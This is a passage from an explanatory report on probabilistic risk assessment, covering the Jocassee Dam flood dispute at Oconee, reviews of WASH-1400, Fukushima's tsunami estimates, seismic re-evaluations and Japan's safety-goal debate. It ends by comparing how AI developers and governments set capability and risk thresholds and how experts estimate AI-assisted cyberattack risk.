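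Part of the gap arose because the 1984 analysts left out several causes of dam failure. The NRC's *Underestimate of Dam Failure Frequency Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2009), a draft notice to plant owners, lists them as earthquakes, water flowing over the top, leaks along a pipe through the dam, and spillways breaking up during floods. Together these had caused most failures of dams like Jocassee. The 1984 analysts had engineering reasons for thinking these causes did not apply to Jocassee, but the NRC staff objected that a PRA should exclude a cause only if it is physically impossible.

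*Oconee Flood Protection and the Jocassee Dam Hazard Basis*, a draft internal NRC memo by Cunningham, Hiland and Gitter, describes a simpler mistake, in which Duke left out the failures of earthen dams but kept those dams' years of operation in the total. In the NRC's 2009 count, for example, dividing only the 6 rockfill failures by the 133,000 dam-years for both types would give about 4.5 failures per 100,000 dam-years, less than a quarter of the correct rate.

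In the most careful of the NRC's estimates, *Generic Failure Rate Evaluation for Jocassee Dam*, Vail, Ferrante and Mitman (2010) started with 13 failures of American rockfill dams or dams built partly of rock. They dropped dams under 50 feet high, failures before 1900, and failures during construction or within a few years of it, because Jocassee had been standing since the 1970s. That left six failures in 21,490 dam-years. Their Bayesian estimate used a gamma prior based on 84 failures of large dams of all types, with shape 0.8333 and rate 2,589 dam-years. The posterior mean is (0.8333 + 6)/(2,589 + 21,490), or 2.8 in 10,000 per year, with a 90 per cent range of 1.3 to 4.8 in 10,000. The prior probably counts the six failures a second time, but it has little weight beside 21,490 dam-years of data.

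Unlike the dispute over large pipe breaks, this one involved events that had happened. At Duke's frequency, 21,490 dam-years would produce about 0.3 failures on average, but six had occurred. Duke could object that its figure did not include floods. Vail and colleagues counted four failures since 1940, two of which, at Taum Sauk in Missouri and at Skagway, involved a flood or an overfilled reservoir. Without those, two failures in 13,889 dam-years still give 1.4 per 10,000 dam-years, eleven times Duke's figure. Duke could reasonably have rejected the remaining two as well, because one was at a mine-waste dam and the other at a dam only 54 feet high. But even with no failures, the Jeffreys estimate would be 3.6 per 100,000 dam-years, nearly three times Duke's.

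Duke's better argument was that Jocassee was safer than the average dam. In 2008 Duke told the NRC that a failure in normal conditions was "not credible" because of the dam's design, construction and regular inspections. Duke may have been right. Vail and colleagues conceded that their databases did not show how well each dam was built or maintained, so they could not say whether Jocassee was less likely to fail than average. But for Duke's figure to be correct, Jocassee had to be more than twenty times safer than the average large rockfill dam, and Duke had no failure data to show that.

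NRC staff also disagreed somewhat among themselves. In a January 2010 NRC e-mail, Ferrante wrote that a figure of about 5 in 100,000 had been removed from a draft research report, and he worried that readers could misuse the remaining text to support a low frequency. He accepted the researchers' point that not every dam failure seriously threatens a plant miles away. Splitting the record by cause of failure would not have settled the matter because, according to NRC slides, it might have made the distributions too wide to use with confidence.

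The choice of dam-failure frequency determined whether the plant was above or below the NRC's core damage figure. Mitman divides Duke's 1998 flood CDF of 5.9 in a million by Duke's dam-failure frequency, which implies that a dam failure had a 45 per cent chance of damaging the core. With the NRC's frequency, the flood CDF becomes 1.3 in 10,000. Duke had also told the NRC in 2008 that if water came over the walls, the Standby Shutdown Facility would fail and core damage would follow 8 to 9 hours after the dam broke. If every dam failure had that result, the CDF from this cause alone would be 2.8 in 10,000. Mitman gives the same figure for the LERF, which is harder to accept because Duke expected the containment to fail only after 59 to 68 hours, which could be long enough to evacuate people nearby.

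### From frequency to flood height

In April 2009 the NRC told Duke that a failure of Jocassee Dam was "a credible event and needs to be addressed deterministically". Duke now had to assume that the dam would fail and show that the plant could cope. Until then, Duke had treated dam failure as outside the design basis and, in the words of its 2008 letter, quoted by Ake, "managed as a risk assessment issue". By December 2009, according to NRC e-mails, the agency's staff were preparing a justification for ordering improvements in case Duke refused to make them.

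The next dispute was over the height of the water. Duke had raised the walls to 7.5 feet by February 2009. It expected a newer flood model to give lower levels than the 1992 study, but the model predicted about 18.5 feet of water at the Standby Shutdown Facility. In June 2010 the NRC recorded Duke's commitments in a confirmatory action letter. In January 2011, two months before Fukushima, the agency accepted a 19.5-foot flood scenario as the plant's new basis for flood protection.

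That scenario was a "sunny-day" failure, in which the dam breaks without a storm or an earthquake. Some NRC staff thought it too mild. In a formal dissent from the 2009 letter, one argued that Duke should consider water flowing over the dam, which would cause the worst flood. According to the NRC record of the dissent, Duke's storm analysis had not allowed for an earlier storm that left the ground saturated. Another staff member disputed that Duke's assumed reservoir levels were bounding, according to the NRC. Assuming that the dam would fail had removed one uncertain number from the dispute, but the staff still had to decide how severe a flood to assume.

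On 5 March 2012, the NRC warned other owners about the low dam-failure frequency (NRC, *Information Notices*, 2012). Duke revised its Oconee flood analysis again after Fukushima, and the NRC accepted the 2015 version as an alternative way to meet the 2010 letter. NRC staff now considered a sunny-day dam failure unlikely but reasonable to assume, and ruled out failures caused by earthquakes or overflow as unreasonable to assume.

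In June 2016 the NRC announced that Duke's completed modifications would adequately protect the plant if Jocassee Dam failed. It closed the 2010 letter on 20 June and left some other flooding issues for its staff to handle separately. This was eight years after the agency's first formal request for information, according to World Nuclear News' *Oconee flood protection improvements complete*.

Mitman disputes that the problem was solved. He found no record that Duke had protected the plant to the depth set in 2011, and argues that the NRC never withdrew that requirement. The two accounts probably differ because the NRC judged the finished work against the 2015 analysis. Mitman does not accept that analysis as a substitute for the 2011 requirement, because the staff had reviewed it for reasonableness and not for adequate protection. He also complains that Duke's 2021 application for another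 licence renewal still used the old frequency of 1.3 in 100,000.

### When the argument about frequency can stop

The NRC could stop arguing about the exact frequency at Oconee because even Duke's estimate was high by the standards applied to other accidents. Mitman compares it with the frequency of a large loss-of-coolant accident, which the NRC then put at about 2 in a million per year. Every American plant must have redundant emergency cooling for that accident. Duke's figure made dam failure more than six times as likely, yet the plant's only defence against it was a single building with no backup.

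The likely consequences mattered as much as the frequency. The flood would have disabled the main and emergency power supplies, the emergency cooling and the Standby Shutdown Facility together, so the plant had no defence in depth against it. Engineers could also design flood walls from the depth of the water without knowing how often the dam would fail. More research was unlikely to settle the frequency soon, because waiting another decade would have told them almost nothing about how often one dam would fail.

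If any of these conditions had been missing, the frequency would have mattered more. A regulator can't demand protection against every event someone considers possible, and a plant needs no new protection against an event it can already survive. A precise frequency matters most when protection is very expensive, because the regulator then has to weigh the cost against the expected harm.

Even at Oconee, the NRC needed a rough frequency. It can require measures for adequate protection without showing that they are worth their cost, but its staff first had to show that the risk was significant. According to an NRC e-mail, the staff thought that an event certain to damage the core would be a significant risk if its frequency was 1 in 10,000 per year. Duke's figure was well below that level, and the staff's was above it.

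The frequency also affected how quickly Duke had to act. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the plant lacked adequate protection but could safely run for two more years while Duke resolved the problem. At the NRC's later estimate of 2.8 in 10,000 per year, the chance of a dam failure over those two years was about 1 in 1,800. They also noted that Duke and FERC inspected the dam regularly and that a drought had lowered the lake to 23 feet below its full level.

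## How well have the estimated frequencies held up?

No plant will run long enough to show whether its core damage frequency (CDF) is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. But reviewers can check how analysts produced an estimate, and researchers can count accidents across all the world's reactors. Later studies also show how much estimates change with better evidence.

### The first estimate and its reviewers

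WASH-1400 estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 5 in 1,000 per year for a fleet of 100 reactors. When the NRC published the study in October 1975, it said in a press release that people living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. According to a history from the American Nuclear Society, no regulatory report ever had a more hostile reception.

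In 1977, after complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), found the event-tree method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. But the reviewers thought the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. They couldn't say by how much, or whether the core-melt estimate itself was too high or too low.

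The reviewers found that WASH-1400 had raised its estimate by using pessimistic regulatory assumptions and giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. It had also handled shared causes of failure poorly and might have missed some accidents, which lowered the estimate. It had studied only two reactors and applied the results to about a hundred without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

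One calculation drew particular scorn. The analysts wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion demands. If 1 per cent of single failures have a cause that disables all the rods, all three fail once in a million demands. WASH-1400's analysts took the geometric mean of these two results:

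| Assumption | Calculation | Probability that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0001³ | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 per cent of failures disable all the rods | 0.01 × 0.0001 | 1 in a million |
| Geometric mean, used in WASH-1400 | √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) | 1 in a billion |
| Arithmetic mean | (10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) / 2 | 1 in 2 million |

Lewis and colleagues called the lower bound absurd because it assumed that control rods never share a cause of failure. The geometric mean gave that assumption as much weight as the realistic one, and was 500 times smaller than the arithmetic mean. A test at a German reactor had also found the whole shutdown system inoperable, and one such failure in 659 reactor-years implied a failure probability four to five times higher than WASH-1400's.

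Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defends the study's core-melt estimate, arguing that it was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than 4 times too low. But it also estimates that the study's error bars were 13 times too small. So people who disagreed about whether the estimate was too high or too low could still agree that the study was overconfident.

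In January 1979 the NRC accepted the reviewers' findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA, but mainly for comparing accident sequences. Staff who quoted the overall results had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimated frequencies that are far too low to check against experience.

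The following month, the NRC's chairman told a House subcommittee that the industry's safety record supported the agency's approach (*Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, 1979). American commercial reactors had by then run for about 440 reactor-years. The Three Mile Island accident happened a month later. WASH-1400's frequency implied about a 2 per cent chance of a core melt in 440 reactor-years, so the accident was surprising but did not refute the estimate.

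WASH-1400 did better at identifying which accidents mattered. It had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed heavily to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open after a routine disturbance, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

### Counting the world's accidents

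The accident rates that researchers calculated after Fukushima depend heavily on what they counted. Siu and colleagues collected several of these counts and added one for American reactors:

| Accidents included | Number | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors, including early and experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |
| Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 reactor-years |
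| Only Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 reactor-years |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, counted as one | 3 | – | About 5,000 reactor-years |
| Only boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 630 reactor-years |
| Only American water-cooled reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,800 reactor-years |

The median American PRA gives one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, so the counted rates are 4 to 32 times higher. The American count alone does not contradict the PRAs, because at the median PRA's rate the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17 per cent.

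The worldwide count is harder to explain by chance. At the same frequency, 15,400 reactor-years would produce 0.8 accidents on average. There were four, even if the three at Fukushima count as one, and the chance of four or more is below 1 per cent. The world's reactors, past and present, have therefore almost certainly had a higher average accident frequency than the one estimated for today's American plants.

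The NRC can accept that conclusion. It objects, as the first section explained, that reactors differ and have improved, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to one plant's risk today. PRA results for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of twenty. An accident count also can't show how much safer another diesel generator would make a plant, which is the kind of question the agency has to answer. NRC staff used this argument when a member of the public wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to base its CDF on worldwide accidents.

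The count of large early releases can leave out serious accidents because of how the term is defined. Siu and colleagues find only one such release in about 15,200 reactor-years, at Chernobyl. Fukushima does not qualify, although it contaminated a large area, because the authorities began evacuating people about nine hours before the first release.

### The critics' reply

A critic can answer that the accident count doesn't depend on anyone's model. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, argues that risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. If every PRA shares such an assumption, comparing PRAs will not reveal it, but counting accidents eventually will.

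The argument from improvement is also weaker than it looks, because a defender of the estimates could have made it before Three Mile Island and again before Fukushima by pointing to earlier repairs. Owners repaired the weaknesses that each accident exposed, which reduced the risk from known problems, but the dispute is partly about unknown ones.

The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers in 1978, doubted that PRA could give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. His doubt matters more as the estimates fall. Siu and colleagues report CDFs for new designs as low as 1 in 25 million, about 6,500 times lower than the American historical rate. Operating experience cannot confirm a frequency that low, so the estimate depends on the models being complete.

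Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. That seems the right use for the count, which is too crude a basis for setting plant requirements but does show how much of a safety claim depends on analysis.

The PRA estimates that analysts can check have held up fairly well. Failure rates for pumps, valves and similar equipment generally agree with later operating data. In a comparison of five safety systems, PRA estimates were reasonably consistent with experience for four, and the fifth had too little data to judge. Early experts tended to overestimate the frequencies of initiating events that analysts could later count. The worst errors have involved extreme hazards and combinations of failures, where nobody could check the estimate in time.

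### The tsunami at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground about 10 metres above sea level. In 2002 it was planning for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. That year a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published an assessment that implied a much greater danger.

Three earthquakes along the Japan Trench, off Japan's Pacific coast, had produced unusually large tsunamis in about 400 years. None was off Fukushima, but the assessment assumed another could occur anywhere along the trench, at an average rate of one every 133 years. Each such earthquake would break about a quarter of the trench's length, so any given stretch would have one about every 530 years.

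Some specialists doubted that the stretch off Fukushima could produce such an earthquake. Japanese engineers handled disagreements like this with logic trees, and weighted the branches using questionnaires sent to earthquake and tsunami experts. Unlike the SSHAC process, a questionnaire doesn't make experts challenge each other's reasons. Even so, in a 2006 paper, TEPCO engineers estimated the chance of a tsunami above the design height at up to roughly 10 per cent in 50 years, or 1 in 500 per year.

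In 2008 TEPCO calculated that, under the government's assessment, a tsunami could raise the water to 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter further and did not start building defences. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a postponed opportunity that left the plant fatally exposed. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and disabled most of its emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

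The disagreement among specialists did not justify waiting. Even if an analyst had given the government's view a weight of only 10 per cent and assumed that there was otherwise no danger, the mean frequency of such an earthquake off Fukushima would have been 1 in 5,300 per year. If the resulting flood was likely to damage the reactors, this hazard alone would have put the CDF above 1 in 10,000 per year, unless nearly half of these earthquakes produced waves too low to cause such a flood.

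TEPCO's defenders can reasonably question the estimate. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9, much larger than the kind considered in the 2002 assessment, and the water level was close to the estimate partly by coincidence. Japan's Supreme Court concluded in 2022 that a sea wall built to the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept the water out. But watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have helped against a wide range of tsunamis, and TEPCO did not need an exact frequency or height to install them.

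The estimates were flawed, but TEPCO's use of them was the larger failure. They were already high enough to warrant action, yet the company treated an unresolved scientific dispute as a reason to keep the existing design. Zheng and colleagues also blame Japan's regulatory system, which relied on fixed design assumptions and was slow to add PRA to its rules.

### Earthquake estimates that rose again

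American estimates of earthquake hazard fell in the early 1990s, when Livermore revised its study, and rose again a decade later. The NRC's *Issue 199* reports that in the 1990s the agency calculated how often shaking at 29 sites in the central and eastern United States would exceed the level the plants were designed for. The median was 1 in 100,000 per year. By 2004, preliminary results from the US Geological Survey had raised it to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mostly because of new models of how the ground shakes.

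NRC staff recognised the problem while reviewing applications for new reactor sites, which used the newer data. In 2005 they opened a formal investigation of existing plants. Engineers build in extra strength, so shaking above the design level does not necessarily damage a reactor. The staff therefore also had to estimate how the change affected CDF.

They finished that work in 2010, after assessing 96 reactors. For some, the estimated CDF from earthquakes had risen by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the regulator would not normally consider an owner's proposal for a change that raised CDF by that much. The plants had not changed, but analysts now thought they had always been riskier than earlier estimates showed.

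The staff saw no immediate safety problem, because no reactor's earthquake CDF was above 1 in 10,000. This comparison was generous, because the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000 covers core damage from all causes. A plant that reached it through earthquakes alone would exceed it once fires, floods and pipe breaks were counted.

Fukushima then speeded things up. In March 2012 the NRC told every plant to recalculate its earthquake hazard with current methods and compare the result with its design. What owners had to do next depended on how far, and at what frequencies of vibration, the new hazard exceeded the old design:

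| Requirement | Sites |
|---|---|
| Re-evaluate the earthquake hazard | 61 |
| Check quickly whether key safety equipment needed strengthening | 34 |
| Check equipment sensitive to rapid vibration | 34 |
| Check the pools that hold used fuel | 38 |
| Carry out a full seismic PRA | 20, later reduced to 18 |

The quick checks led to modifications at 15 plants. Plants outside the western states finished the upgrades that did not require a shutdown by December 2016, and those in the western states did so by June 2018. The owners of Pilgrim, Indian Point and Palisades put off their seismic PRAs because they were about to close the plants. The NRC has since told the remaining sites that it needs no further action from them.

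The system corrected itself without an earthquake disaster in the United States. But almost seven years passed between the start of the investigation and the letters to owners, and the re-evaluation became universal only because of an accident in another country.

### What wider uncertainty can repair

The earthquake revision corrected the frequency of an event that was already in the model. Wider uncertainty distributions can help with such errors. If the 1990s estimate had been a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, a sevenfold increase would have been within its range. Its mean would also have been 2.7 times the median, so a regulator using the mean would already have allowed for part of the increase. The overconfidence in WASH-1400 mattered because the distribution has to be wide enough to include the true frequency.

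Widening the distribution for an accident frequency does not account for events that analysts left out. WASH-1400 gave the 1975 Browns Ferry fire only cursory treatment, and Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added little risk. Analysts developed detailed fire models only afterwards. Most early PRAs also covered only reactors at full power, until a 1990 French study found that the CDF during shutdown could be about as high under some conditions. In that case, including shutdown would roughly double the total CDF.

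A regulator could add a general allowance for omissions, based on how much earlier PRAs had missed. The total would then better reflect the risk, but the allowance wouldn't help an owner decide what to repair. The NRC's analysts usually leave uncertainty about omissions out of the calculation, and the agency relies on defence in depth and safety margins to cover it. For example, a spare generator in a separate building can help in accidents that nobody has listed.

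Failures with a shared cause also need a change to the model. Suppose two pumps each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 demand in a million. But if 5 per cent of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, both fail on about 5 demands in 100,000, fifty times as often. If the analyst keeps the independence assumption and gives the single failure rate used for both pumps an error factor of 10, with the same mean, the result rises only sevenfold. The analyst has to add the shared cause explicitly and then estimate how uncertain it is.

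These errors occurred together at Fukushima. The plant's tsunami estimate was too low, and the water disabled backup equipment at several reactors. A PRA of one reactor would have missed much of that danger, even with a wide distribution for each generator's failure rate.

### Japan's argument over safety goals

Japan is now debating whether to adopt formal safety goals, after years of relying on interim figures from its pre-Fukushima regulator. According to Zheng and colleagues, owners report core damage frequencies of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. For some hazards, including earthquakes and tsunamis, the figures range from 1 in 10 million down to 1 in 10 billion.

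These are remarkable claims for a country where three reactors melted down in 2011, even allowing for the many improvements since. If there is 1 chance in 1,000 that a tsunami model has missed something and the true frequency is 1 in 100,000, that possibility alone makes the mean frequency at least 1 in 100 million, a hundred times the lowest figure reported.

Zheng and colleagues worry that, with such results, every plant in Japan would easily meet a safety goal set at the usual CDF of 1 in 10,000, and owners would have no reason to improve. They fear a new version of the "safety myth", the belief before 2011 that a plant was safe because it complied with the rules. A goal of 1 in a million could be just as harmful, because owners might adjust their models until their plants passed. Japan's regulator comments on the owners' PRAs but does not rigorously verify them.

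They propose that the regulator set firm limits on harm, such as the interim figure of 1 in a million per year for a release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137. (Fukushima released about 11,000.) Each owner would then set a CDF target below its own current estimate. A plant at 5 in 100,000 might aim for 1 in 100,000. Owners would update their targets in a safety review every ten years.

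An owner could still meet its target by changing the model instead of the plant, so Zheng and colleagues would also require physical improvements and a stricter review of the PRAs. Those requirements may do more for safety than the target, because the target is based on the owner's own estimate, and accidents are so rare that the operating record may not show the estimate was too optimistic until one happens.

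## Has anyone set limits on AI danger in this way?

Researchers can partly check nuclear accident estimates against thousands of reactor-years of operation. Nobody has a comparable record for the catastrophes people fear from artificial intelligence (AI), such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help. Developers and governments have begun to set limits anyway. As of late 2026, most of these limits concern what an AI system can do, and none of the main ones sets an acceptable frequency of harm.

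### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a stated harm. The NRC's health objectives are one example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites another from aviation, an American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A similar rule for AI might require that releasing a model add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual probability of an attack that kills more than 50 people.

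A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. If tests show that the model can do it, the developer has to add safeguards or delay the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds, as a proxy for risk.

Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk because risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want to do with it, and how well their targets are defended. A model that can break into an ordinary company's network may prevent more attacks than it causes if only a hundred vetted security firms can use it, but it may cause more than it prevents if anyone can download it.

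Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare how three leading developers define their thresholds for cyberattacks:

| Developer | What triggers extra safeguards | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level (2025) | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
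| OpenAI, "Critical" level (2025) | The model can develop attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Capability |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | – |

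Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, but it gives no figure for "severe". Anthropic said in its earlier policy that the right cyber threshold was still unclear. It dropped the cyber category from the 2026 version but continues to test for cyber abilities.

The test results also measure capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, it published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. According to Anterola and colleagues, the card covers attempts to break into a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, and no model from before 2026 had completed any.

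A success rate of 2 in 10 is only the probability of finishing the test. To estimate the risk from it, an analyst would need to know how many criminals would use the model, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. The rate also depends on how much computing the testers allow. Allowing ten times as much improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, so a developer could stay below a threshold by allowing little computing in its tests.

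Developers also often look at marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the previous model and each new model raises the risk by 10 per cent, every release may look acceptable, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was.

### What governments ask for

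In 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed that AI developers estimate expected harm and use the estimate to help set their capability thresholds. They did not want developers to base release decisions on the estimate alone. At a summit in Seoul the same year, 16 developers promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable unless reduced, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

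Most developers kept that promise by setting capability thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve company policies in 2025. Nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development.

The most detailed official text is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Its fourth commitment (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires them to specify criteria for acceptable risk, judge each model against those criteria, and then decide whether to proceed with developing, releasing or using it.

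The code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Companies choose their own, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, much as Swedish plant owners set their own core damage objectives. Companies must define this level in advance as measurable tiers based on what the model can do. A company therefore cannot relax its standards when a finished model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but it can still choose lax standards at the start.

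Companies must also leave a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin should allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around. The code does not specify how large the margin should be. It also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on what those methods are.

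California and New York have set numerical thresholds for harm but not for its probability. Their laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law, SB 53, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for exceeding a risk limit common to all developers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are still no widely accepted criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

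### Adapting PRA to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a method and a workbook for estimating an AI system's risks. The method starts with a hazard analysis, in which the assessor works through a list of the system's "aspects" instead of choosing from familiar scenarios. These aspects include its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it has access to, and the areas of life it could affect. For each one, the assessor considers what harm the system could do by being good at something and by being bad at it.

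The assessor then traces risk pathways, the chains of events that lead from the system to harm. One way is to start from a capability, such as writing persuasive messages, and follow its possible effects on society. Another is to start from a harm, such as a failed power grid, and look for the capabilities that would make it possible.

Each pathway gets a likelihood band and a severity band, with severity running from marginal to globally catastrophic. The bands span orders of magnitude because there are too few data for precise estimates. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and the workbook combines the results into a report card. Murray, Barrett and colleagues quote the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

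P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying uncertain factors can produce a wide range. Suppose an assessor puts the first factor between 10 and 100 per cent, the second between 1 and 10 per cent, and the third between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Each range covers a factor of ten, but the product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the assessor could not say whether the system met it.

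AI assessors can't combine the failure rates of separate parts, as nuclear analysts do with pumps and valves, because nobody can yet divide a modern AI model into such parts. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI model to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, looked at how risk models are used in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five industries combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before allowing a release. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers. They also concede that today's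 AI systems are too opaque for strong guarantees, and call for research into systems whose safety developers could prove.

### Five experts and one step of an attack

The best-documented elicitation covers one step of a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined a criminal group that tricks an employee of a large American company into giving it access, installs malware (harmful software), and then steals data or demands a ransom. They asked experts how likely the group was to create the malware successfully with help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a 25 per cent chance of success without this help.

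The answer depends on how capable the model is, so the experts considered five hypothetical models. For each, they saw the hardest task the model could solve from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, a rough measure of its difficulty.

Murray and colleagues invited twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI, and nine attended the two-hour online workshop. Two left halfway through, and the analysts later excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so the estimates for the three hardest tasks come from only five people. The experts worked in two groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and give an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it.

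The table shows the final estimates, with the means calculated from the published answers:

| Fastest human time for the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Mean of all experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

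The pooling rule was the arithmetic mean. Unlike in the pipe-break study, the choice of rule makes little difference here, because the answers differ by only a factor of two. For the hardest task, the geometric mean would be 56 per cent instead of 58.

The experts were clearly split, and none gave an estimate for the hardest task close to the mean of 58 per cent. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them greatly. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so solving puzzles is weak evidence that a model could help with real attacks. Group A expected the model to add more than three times as much to the 25 per cent baseline as Group B did.

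Agreement within each group is weak evidence because its members had heard the same arguments. One expert in Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75 per cent to 30 per cent after the discussion. Unlike members of a SSHAC panel, the two groups did not have to answer each other's arguments before giving their final estimates. With only five people, a different division into groups might have produced different numbers.

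The hardest case was soon no longer hypothetical. The best models had solved about 93 per cent of Cybench by July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. The study therefore gives two quite different answers for present-day models, and the benchmark is now too easy to measure how much further they have advanced.

### From one step to a yearly loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went on to model nine complete types of attack. For each, they multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. For a study of one type, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, they approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They asked each expert to provide up to 50 estimates, one for every combination of ten inputs and five levels of AI capability, and to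 revise them after a workshop.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws all the inputs from that expert's distributions, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this many times. The result is an equal-weight mixture, the rule that the Yucca Mountain analysts used. Taking every input from the same expert has the advantage of keeping that expert's judgements together. If an expert is pessimistic about both the number of attackers and the damage they do, the calculated chance of very high losses is greater than it would be if each input came from a separately chosen expert.

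The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities of success, which can't exceed 100 per cent. Some seemed to judge their own uncertainty poorly. One apparently overlooked the baseline figure and gave an estimate a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. The combined distribution was so skewed that its mean was above its 75th percentile.

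Asking people for thousands of estimates is slow and expensive, so for the other types of attack the analysts used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. In the ransomware study, where they could compare human and simulated experts, the humans expected AI to increase the total risk much more, in some cases over ten times as much. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

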